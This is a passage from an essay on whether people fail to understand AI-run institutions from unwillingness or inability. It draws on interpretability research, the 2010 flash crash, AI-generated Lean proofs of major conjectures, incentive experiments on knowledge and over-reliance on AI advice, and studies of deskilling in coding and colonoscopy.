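and then has to start again. With a ceiling of 0.9, a person reaches 0.8 after $t \ln 4$ hours, or about 1.4 learning times. A system that changes sooner than that will always be ahead of her, whether it lasts two hours or ten years.

The table compares her results with those of a team of ten and shows what she could achieve alone if the agency opened its files.

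| Version of the agency | Alone | Team of ten | Alone, with open files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, one year of study | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Complex, one year of study | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Rewritten after two hours of study | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.57 |

A team can help with complexity and speed, but not with opacity. Ten people can do twenty hours of study within a day, but if none of them can see the files, they know no more than one person would. Even the gain in speed is optimistic, because it assumes that the team divides the work perfectly and that somebody can combine the results instantly. Humphreys mentions scientific projects in which no single person understands the whole. A team like that might produce an excellent report on every part of the agency and still misjudge the agency as a whole.

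The speed figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because a rewrite rarely makes everything the resident has learned out of date. If half of it survived each rewrite, her chance just before the next one would eventually level off at about 0.62. If nine-tenths survived, it would level off at 0.78, which is nearly adequate. An agency could therefore change its software every day without confusing people much, as long as the changes were small. But if the software were complex enough to take 5,000 hours to learn and were rewritten every two hours, her chance would rise by less than 0.0002 between rewrites, and a team of ten would do hardly better.

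### What people can see inside a model

As of June 2026, according to Schliesser, neither users nor engineers could follow in real time the steps that lead to a language model's output, and he doubted that they could always do so afterwards. Investigators might establish that a model's answer contributed to a disaster and still be unsure which instructions or internal states had produced the answer. Schliesser pointed out that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorders that investigators use to work out why an aircraft crashed.

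Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity directly, and sometimes they succeed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a March 2025 paper by researchers at Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed short prompts. When the prompt called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found activity that represented Texas and then activity that led to Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento. They fully understood this behaviour, in the sense that they could say what would change it and then change it.

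But the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said a person needed a few hours to understand the results even for a prompt of tens of words. A benefits agent would read files of several thousand words. If fifty words took three hours and the work grew in proportion to length, an auditor would need 300 hours to understand one decision based on a 5,000-word file. Newer tools may be quicker, but newer models also do much more between the question and the answer, so it isn't clear that explanation has been catching up.

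Some of Schliesser's readers disputed how new the problem is. Kenny Easwaran thought that relying on a language model is much like relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed. D. S. Battistoli replied that a ruler can at least send an auditor to ask officials why they did what they did. Another reader pointed out that many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. She had often found in that text why a model had done something odd, though she added that nothing guarantees people will be able to follow it. (Officials don't always give a reliable account of their own reasons either.)

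An auditor who only wants to know whether the agency pays people correctly may not need to look inside the model. She can submit test applications to which she knows the right answers. Changing the agency's behaviour can be harder. Battistoli gives the example of a tool that Amazon trained on old CVs and staff records to pick promising recruits. The tool marked down CVs with words that suggested the applicant was a woman. According to Battistoli, Amazon noticed this and had a good idea of which data had caused it, but retraining didn't fix the problem, and the company gave the tool up. Amazon could judge the tool very well but couldn't say what change, short of scrapping it, would correct it.

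### Thirty-six minutes in May

An automated system can finish acting before anyone has begun to study it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent. The two federal regulators responsible, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their staff's explanation on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

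The explanation was fairly simple. A mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market that day and on other days, and he later pleaded guilty. The regulators' report had not identified him, and economists still disagree about how much he contributed.

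Traders could not have worked out what was happening during the crash. A team with legal powers to demand records could work out most of it afterwards, because the records stayed the same while the team read them. The crash was therefore not beyond human understanding, but it happened too fast for anyone to understand it in time to stop it.

The delay matters in the benefits agency too. If its agents wrongly refused a thousand families in one minute, auditors could study the decisions for years, but the families would need the money that month. Schliesser includes timing in his definition of opacity, which covers a decision-maker's inability to survey the steps "in a timely manner". Humphreys made the related point that a weather forecast is worthless if the computer finishes it after the weather has arrived.

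### A proof that nobody could explain

Mathematical proofs come closer to isolating the effect of complexity. A published proof doesn't change while people study it, anyone may read it, and some of the people who most want to understand it have trained for decades to do so. AI systems produced a large number of proofs in 2026.

The most famous example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, and it tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof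 of the Riemann Hypothesis* that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the code and found no comments.

A person reading one line every five seconds would need about 23,600 hours, or twelve working years, to read the proof once. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, about 50,000 times as fast. The Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after the release. Volunteers had by then confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a subtly different one, and had run the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. They expressed full confidence in the proof and looked forward to later work that would explain its ideas.

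Maier wrote on 23 November that no one, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The mathematicians had verified the proof without understanding it. They could not say which ideas the argument depended on, or what would go wrong if someone tried it on a slightly different problem. If the purpose of a proof is to establish a theorem, they could still judge that this one served its purpose, with more certainty than anyone will ever have that a benefits agency serves its own. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should also give people a reason to believe the theorem that they can share and, in principle, check for themselves without trusting anyone else.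 By that standard, a proof with 17 million lines that no human has read is inadequate.

### Impossible, expensive or badly written

It is close to impossible for one busy mathematician to spend twelve years reading the proof. A hundred mathematicians could split it and finish in about six weeks, but each would have read only 1 percent of it, and none would know how the parts fitted together.

The twelve-year reading time was out of date within a week. Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems never used. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report in the Chinese technology press, this saved at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never ran. Then, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite that proves exactly the same theorems. According to Rubinstein (2026),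 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. At five seconds a line, the compact edition takes 106 hours to read and the readable one 417, or roughly three to ten weeks instead of twelve years.

More than 99 percent of the length therefore came from how Alpöge and Claude had first written the proof, not from the theorem itself. Deleting unused code had not revealed this because the first version, though needlessly long, used nearly all of its code.

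Five seconds a line is a reading speed, and a line of the compact edition probably takes longer to understand than a line of the original. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that many AI proofs have equivalent versions that people would find easier, and that length is one obvious measure of this if readers can rely on a shared library of known results. An AI that fails to define a useful concept has to spell it out every time. The two editions only partly support his suggestion, because Sernau's team used four times as many lines when writing for human readers as when writing for brevity.

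People who will never read the code can already follow a rough outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives one in three steps. First, an arithmetical argument sets an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. Second, a zero of the function to the right of the line would push those sums over the limit, so no such zero exists. Third, a symmetry of the function rules out zeros to the left as well. Almost all the difficulty is in establishing the limit, and for that step readers of the outline still depend mostly on the machine checks.

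Rubinstein has gone further with a guide he wrote with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright.

Nobody knows how much work remains. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, and that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the past fifty years of number theory. If so, even a specialist would have to learn several neighbouring specialities. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, expects the code to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but says no one knows where they are.

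The proof seems to take specialists a lot of effort to understand, though much of the original effort was due to poor exposition. Nothing so far suggests that they can't understand it, but they have had only two weeks. A citizen who wanted to follow the details would first need several years of university mathematics. The case doesn't show whether people could understand the proof without AI, since Claude helped write the short version and other AI systems helped with the guide. Understanding it also depends on trained number theorists, and there could be fewer of them if machines do most of the proving.

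Even mathematicians may not have enough motive to make complex proofs understandable. McBurnett cites a lecture in which Terence Tao argued that mathematical culture gives too much credit for being the first to prove something and too little for "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. A mathematician who spends three years making Claude's argument readable greatly helps everyone else in the field, but she may get less credit than she would for proving a small theorem of her own.

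Other AI proofs support the same conclusion. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), almost no human had understood any of them by the following day. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for as long as he had known her, so she had both motive and training. After a single evening, she complained that the writing was unclear and full of references to earlier work, with no explanation of why they applied. A better-written proof would answer that kind of complaint.

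A month later an AI system at the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns formulas that turn a string of zeros and ones into a number between 0 and 1. If such a formula has degree $d$ and its value varies by a fixed amount from string to string, some position in the string must have an influence of at least one over a polynomial in $d$, however long the string is. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this implies a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

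Lean had certified this proof too, but independent experts were still reviewing it when InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) appeared on 8 November. Four researchers, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, were studying the full proof and preparing a shorter account of it. They had already proved a special case of the conjecture, so they started with much of the relevant background. Nobody had done work as close to the argument for the Riemann hypothesis, which also draws on far more of mathematics.

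When somebody rewrites a proof in a shorter form, a computer can confirm within hours that the new version proves the same theorem, so mathematicians lose nothing by studying the easier one. The schoolteacher has no program that can confirm that a short, clear description of the benefits agency matches what its agents do. The description might leave out the wrongful refusals, and she would have to go back to the agency's own decisions to find out.

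## How to tell unwillingness from inability

The retired caseworker and the schoolteacher would both tell a survey that they don't know whether the benefits agency does its job. To find out which of them is unwilling to learn and which is unable, the city could raise the reward for understanding the agency, then measure how much each woman studies and how well she understands it. For either woman, it might find that:

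- She studies no more than before. The reward may be too small, or she may not know there is anything to learn. She may also have judged, perhaps correctly, that studying wouldn't help. This result reveals little about what she could learn.
- She studies more and understands more. At least part of her ignorance was a choice.
- She studies more and understands no better. Something other than motivation is holding her back, at least over the hours she put in.
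- She gives better answers without having studied. She already knew more than she had let on.

The closest experiments so far have used political quizzes, reasoning puzzles and advice from AI.

### Paying for political facts

For *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge*, Prior and Lupia (2008) asked 1,220 Americans 14 questions in the last weeks before the 2004 presidential election. The questions included how long a senator's term lasts and what share of Americans lived in poverty. They offered a random half of the sample $1 for each correct answer. They also gave a random half 24 hours for the whole quiz, and everyone else one minute per question. The table gives the average number of correct answers.

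| | One minute per question | 24 hours for all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| No pay | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| $1 per correct answer | 5.0 | 5.6 |

Offering money alone raised the score by 11 percent, offering extra time alone by 18 percent, and offering both by 24 percent. People offered money or extra time also spent longer on the questions, and those who spent longer did better. This suggests that the lower scores came from unwillingness rather than inability.

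But hardly anyone can learn much about politics in a minute. The extra half a question that people got right for money was probably something they already knew and hadn't bothered to recall. Those who followed politics "some of the time" went from 3.9 correct answers to 5.2 with money alone. Those who followed it rarely or never did no better for money with only a minute, presumably because they had little to recall. A day let them look things up, and with both money and a day they went from 3.5 to 4.6.

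Even the paid group with a full day got only five or six answers out of 14, which a sceptic could raise as an objection, as the political science site Good Authority pointed out. This isn't good evidence of inability, because the respondents took the quiz online and could probably have looked up most of the answers. If each answer took ten minutes to find, they were working for $6 an hour, which may have been too little to make them look.

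Downs's voter weighs a benefit she will almost certainly never receive, so it matters whether people respond to uncertain rewards as they do to certain ones. Jamieson and Weller (2019), in *The Effects of Certain and Uncertain Incentives on Effort and Knowledge Accuracy*, found that both kinds of reward increased effort and accuracy on knowledge questions. When the expected value was the same, the probability of getting the money made no difference. This fits Downs, but the finding is hard to test at the odds his voter faces, because a one-in-a-million chance with an expected value of only a dollar would require a million-dollar prize.

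Payment also changes the answers people give out of party loyalty. Republicans and Democrats each tend to overestimate unemployment when the president is from the other party. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments on such gaps. In the first, paying for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties by about 55 percent. In the second, it narrowed the gap by 60 percent, and by 80 percent when people were also paid for admitting that they didn't know.

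Bullock and colleagues think much of the gap was never real, because people were cheering for their side or knew that they were guessing. Somin discusses an earlier version of the work in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Political Ignorance and Partisan Bias Go Down When Survey Respondents Are Rewarded*, and doubts that committed partisans secretly know better. He prefers the economist Bryan Caplan's explanation that they believe their answers but think more carefully when a mistake loses them money. If Caplan is right, paid respondents should take longer over each question, whereas people who merely stop cheering wouldn't need to. On either account, respondents could do better than their unpaid answers suggested. Somin adds that a real election is like the unpaid condition, since a voter loses nothing by being wrong.

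The payments for "don't know" are also relevant to Friedman's claim that voters don't realise how ignorant they are. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this. Friedman could probably accept this conclusion, because a person can admit she doesn't know the unemployment rate and still feel she knows enough to vote.

### A month's income for the right answer

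People can recall or look up the answer to a quiz question, but they have to work out a reasoning problem. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 students in Nairobi several problems that people are known to get wrong. One asked for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10, but the right answer is 5. Another asked how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, given how rare the disease is and how often the test is wrong. The right answer was about 8 percent, but most students' answers were far too high.

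Some students could win 130 shillings, or about $1.30, for a right answer, while others could win 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income. Students offered the larger prize spent 39 percent longer on the problems. They were right about 48 percent of the time on questions like the one about the bat and ball, compared with 38 percent for the smaller prize, but did not do significantly better on the other five kinds of task. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent depending on the task.

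Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected the larger prize to improve performance by about 25 percent, which was more than it did. An extra minute spent on a problem went with only about one percentage point more accuracy. The students in the experiment worked harder but their answers improved little, which looks like inability.

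Overconfidence may be part of the explanation, a possibility Enke and colleagues mention. Students rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 7, and the average was 6.2 on a logic puzzle with cards, where only about a third of the answers were right. Somebody who is sure of her answer has little reason to keep thinking, however large the prize, so some of these students may not have known there was anything left to work out.

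Success on the card puzzle also depended heavily on how it was presented. Students saw four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, and had to choose which to turn over to check whether every even number had green on its back. 14 percent of answers were right. When the same logical problem was about checking whether anyone under 18 was drinking alcohol in a bar, 57 percent were right. Raising pay a hundredfold made no significant difference to either version. The students were unable to solve the abstract version in a few minutes without training, but most could probably have learned to.

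### Reaching a limit or stopping short

Even if a large reward barely improves accuracy, people may not have reached the limit of their ability. *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) describes an experiment in which 52 people looked at a display of coloured balls and had to decide whether 49 or 51 were red. They had no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls. A right answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point improved the person's chance of winning money.

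Accuracy should rise with the prize if people choose how much attention to give, but stay the same if they already use all of a fixed capacity for a prize of 5 points. Averaged over the two kinds of display, accuracy rose from 67 percent for 5 points to 71 percent for 40 points and a little over 75 percent for 95. Dean takes this to rule out a fixed capacity. Only 17 percent of participants significantly broke the pattern of accuracy rising with the prize.

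The standard version of the theory, in which each bit of information takes the same effort, also fits badly. Its formula, from the discussion of rational inattention above, was

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 2^{S/\lambda}$$

where $q$ is the chance of being right, $S$ is the prize and $\lambda$ is the price of a bit. An accuracy of 67 percent for 5 points means odds of about 2 to 1, which makes $\lambda$ roughly 5 points. For a prize of 40 points, the odds should then be about $2^8$ to 1, or better than 99 percent. The actual figure was 71 percent. This calculation treats everyone as the same average person, but Dean also compared individuals with the formula and found that 44 percent of them responded significantly less to the prize than it predicts. (Another 19 percent responded more.) For many people, each further bit of information seems to take much more effort than the last.

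This is a problem for the reward test. If the effort of paying attention rises this quickly, a person who could go on will behave almost like a person who can't. People can tell 49 red balls from 51 by counting, but a prize nineteen times as large raised accuracy by only 8 or 9 points, and somebody who saw that result might conclude that they can't.

### Checking an AI's answers

Few residents will ever study the benefits agency for a prize, but its staff may have to review what the AI agents decide, and paying them differently might change how carefully they do it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. She does better to accept it whenever

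$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

$P_{AI}$ is the chance that the AI is right, and $P_H$ is the chance that a person would be right if she worked out the answer herself. She gains $\gamma$ for a right answer and loses $\beta$ for a wrong one. $\lambda$ is the effort of working out the answer.

Suppose a reviewer at the agency would be right 90 percent of the time and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. If checking takes effort worth $1 to her and being right instead of wrong is worth $5, she should accept the AI's answer whenever it is at least 70 percent reliable. She will therefore approve its decisions without checking, although she knows she would be right more often if she checked. If being right were worth $20, the threshold would rise to 85 percent and she would check. An observer who saw her approve everything might think she couldn't follow the cases.

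Holstein and colleagues then had 180 people identify objects in distorted pictures with the help of an AI. Some could earn a bonus for their own correct answers, but only on pictures where the AI had low confidence. This group accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI than people on ordinary pay, and did better overall. Others could earn a smaller bonus on every picture, and many of them pursued the bonus at the expense of accuracy. So people could catch more of the AI's mistakes when they were paid to, but the result depended on which effort the experimenters paid for.

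Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied both the reward and the difficulty of checking the AI's answers. In five studies, 731 people tried to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong. In one study, 114 people solved large mazes for one cent each and for 50 cents each, and they overrelied less when the reward was 50 cents.

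People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions when checking was easier. On large mazes, it helped to show the AI's proposed path drawn on the maze, where a wrong path ran through a wall. On small and medium mazes the drawing made no clear difference, probably because tracing the route unaided was already easy enough. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") helped no more than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version. These people could find the AI's mistakes, and whether they did depended on how much effort it took and what they gained from it.

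Higher stakes did not help in a study of harder judgements. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up disease in creatures built from blocks. An AI gave advice on 40 pictures and was wrong on 12. One group expected a £1.50 bonus and was told the disease was mild, while the other expected £4.50 and was told it was life-threatening. The group with more at stake took longer over each picture but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

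This is weak evidence because the study had only 52 people. The group with more at stake also had to reach a higher accuracy to keep its full bonus, so nerves may have played a part. But the result makes sense when compared with the maze task. Someone who notices that a path goes through a wall knows the AI is wrong, while someone who is unsure whether a creature's bones are the wrong shape may look for another minute, still be unsure, and be tempted to accept the AI's opinion.

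How well people check facts depends partly on the kind of help they get. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether AI-written sentences were accurate. When people saw an AI checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they trusted it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better on the sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest. People also improved with practice, and eventually even the quotations stopped helping them.

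An AI can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers deliberately used a model that got almost all of these details wrong. Some newer models often got them right, so the results don't show how often AI misleads people in practice. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the AI.

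In the third experiment, the researchers also varied the stakes. Without stakes, people who had no AI got 28 percent of the answers right, while people who could consult it got 10 percent right but were much more confident. When each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one lost ten cents, people with access to the AI consulted it a little less often and got 17 percent right. They still said "I don't know" only 2 percent of the time. In the fourth experiment, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, those with AI said "I don't know" 8 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those with the same stakes and no AI.

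The money seems to have worked by making people ignore the AI more often. It can't have taught them much about the films, which they had no good way to check. Paid people with AI still did worse than unpaid people without it, so they had not reached the limit of their ability. They mostly didn't know they needed to be suspicious, which is closer to radical ignorance than to laziness or inability. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related experiments by Shaw and Nave. In these, people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not remove the effect.

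### Why an hour is too short

Each question in these experiments had a right answer that the experimenters already knew. A person could give that answer without knowing how anything worked, so none of the experiments required anyone to understand an institution.

The experiments were also short. The students in Nairobi had up to 100 minutes, and the effort that their larger prize bought was 72 seconds per question on average. Nobody would conclude from that that they could never learn probability. The learning curve gives an idea of how misleading a short test of the benefits agency would be. In the complex version, with a ceiling of 0.9 and a learning time of 500 hours, an hour of study raises a resident's chance of judging the agency correctly by

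$$0.4 \times (1 - e^{-1/500}) \approx 0.0008$$

or less than a tenth of a percentage point. An experiment with 600 people in each group, which is about the size of the one in Nairobi, can reliably detect a rise of about 8 points from a starting point of one half. A resident would need about 112 hours of study to improve that much. After a single hour, the complex agency would look impossible to understand, and so would one that kept all its files secret.

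Rewards for right answers can also mislead an observer. Even with $5,000 at stake, the resident in the complex agency has no reason to start studying, so she might seem not to care. To find out what she could learn, the city would have to pay her for the hours she studied, whether or not she got the answer right.

### A test for the benefits agency

The city could do this with working copies of the agency. Its engineers would put a hidden fault into half of them, such as a rule that underpays large families. Each resident would study one copy for up to six months and then report whether it paid households what the rules allow. If she thought it didn't, she would also name one change to fix it. The engineers would make that change and run the same applications again to see if she was right. This tests both parts of understanding, judging a system and knowing what would change it, but only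 for faults the engineers thought to include.

Some copies would be open and simple, some open and complex, and some simple with closed files. The city would assign residents at random to a copy and to one of four conditions:

- They hear only that they will have to give a report in six months.
- They hear at the start that a correct report will earn $5,000.
- They get $25 an hour for 120 hours of study, whatever they report.
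- They get the same paid hours after a training course.

On the day of the report, the city would offer everyone $50 for a correct report. Residents in every group would then have a reason to say what they knew, so differences between groups would come mainly from what they had learned. The city would also record how many hours each person studied and whether they asked an AI for the answer.

The table shows the learning curve's predicted chance of a correct judgement. It assumes the training course cuts learning time to a fifth, which is a guess.

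| Condition | Open and simple | Open and complex | Closed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $5,000 for a correct report | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 120 paid hours | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 120 paid hours and training | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Promising residents money is nearly enough to get them to understand the simple agency, so those who had ignored it were mostly unwilling rather than unable. The same promise doesn't help them understand the complex agency, and even after three weeks of paid study they understand it about as well as they would if its files were closed. A city that varied only pay and time could therefore mistake a complex agency for a secret one. It can tell them apart by offering training, which helps residents only if they can see the files.

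The city would need about 100 residents in each of the twelve groups to distinguish 0.78 from 0.60 reliably. The hours and prizes would cost nearly $3 million, not including the course and the engineers.

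## How choosing not to learn can become inability

The retired caseworker ignores the benefits agency by choice. She could read its files in a weekend and find out whether it pays people correctly. If she and everybody like her left the files alone for fifteen years, she might no longer be able to find out. She would have forgotten how the benefit rules fit together, and the city would have stopped training people who know them. The engineers, who never had to explain the agents to anyone, would have let them become far more complicated. She would then need more time to understand the agency than she had. Anyone else who looked into it would learn little and sensibly give up, leaving even fewer people asking for explanations.

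Some evidence supports each of these steps, mostly from software development, where AI writes much of the code and people still have to maintain it. Nobody has traced the whole sequence in one institution.

### Skills that nobody expects to need

People may stop learning a skill before any machine can replace it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". When a task looks likely to be automated, firms and workers have less reason to pay for learning it, so they put the money into AI instead. Fewer people then have the skill, which makes automating the task more attractive. If the city expects agents to decide all appeals within three years, it won't start a two-year course for human appeals officers, and hardly anyone would apply. If the agents' decisions later turn out to need checking, nobody will know how to check them.

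Kulveit and colleagues argue for this mechanism but don't measure it. Some employment figures are consistent with it. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12 percent. *Vibe Coding* (2026) mentions that the coding school Momentum Learning closed in April 2024 because, according to its co-founder, AI could already code at a novice's level. But firms may be hiring fewer juniors because AI does their work now, or for reasons unrelated to AI, so the figures don't show that expectations caused the fall.

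Economists have modelled why the market might not correct this. A firm that teaches a worker a general skill may lose her to a competitor, so in the standard account, which *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) sets out, workers pay for the training themselves by accepting low wages while they learn. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes an economy in which novices pick up unwritten knowledge by working for experts, then become experts themselves. If AI lets experts work without novices, novices have nothing to offer in exchange for training. They can't easily borrow to pay for it either, because a lender can't repossess what somebody has learned.

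*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) also provides evidence against anticipatory disinvestment. Employers who received information about automation became more likely to plan further training for their staff. But these were only plans, and the training was in digital skills, legal technology and AI. A city could spend heavily on teaching caseworkers to use the agents without teaching any of them to calculate a payment by hand.

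### Learning with an AI that has the answer

The best-known experiment on AI and coding skill comes from Anthropic. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. Everyone could search the web, and half could also use a chat assistant that was able to write the whole solution. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

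The programmers who had the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026), an essay on AI-written code, gives the averages as 50 percent and 67 percent, a drop of about a quarter, so quoting the result as "17 percent lower" understates it. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs when checking an AI's work. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster. The median programmer ran into three errors without it and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors.

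They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
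| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The differences are large, but the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The overall gap is more reliable because Shen and Tamkin assigned the assistant at random, but it comes from one hour with one library and a quiz straight afterwards. Most of the participants were experienced programmers, but all were beginners with Trio, so the experiment shows people failing to gain a skill rather than losing one.

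*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials with 1,222 people in total. Some had an AI assistant for about the first ten minutes of a problem set, then lost it without warning. The table compares their results on the last three problems with those of people who never had the assistant.

| Trial | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
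|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve the early problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying its answers. When the exclusions were based instead on a test taken before the AI was available, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

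In all three trials, extra skipped problems made up about half the gap in correct answers and extra wrong answers made up the other half, though the difference in skipping in the second trial could be due to chance. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so people who skipped a problem were mostly unwilling to try it, while those who got it wrong had tried and failed. A few minutes with AI seem to have made people a little less willing to try problems and a little less able to solve them. In the second trial, the drop was concentrated among the 61 percent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

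Nobody knows whether such effects last, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those who appeared on the rosters of elite contests. The finding is a correlation, and it relies on guessing from users' records who used AI.

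### Skills that people already have

The most direct evidence about experienced staff comes from medicine. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, looked at 19 experienced doctors who search the bowel for growths that may become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that points out such growths, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 percent of the examinations they performed without the AI. Differences in the patients or the season might explain part of this fall, since nobody assigned the AI at random.

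*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors didn't get significantly worse either.

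The studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when they did worse without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that could switch its AI off for a few months, but less so for a city that has handed its benefits agency over to AI and never intends to take it back.

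### Code that nobody has read

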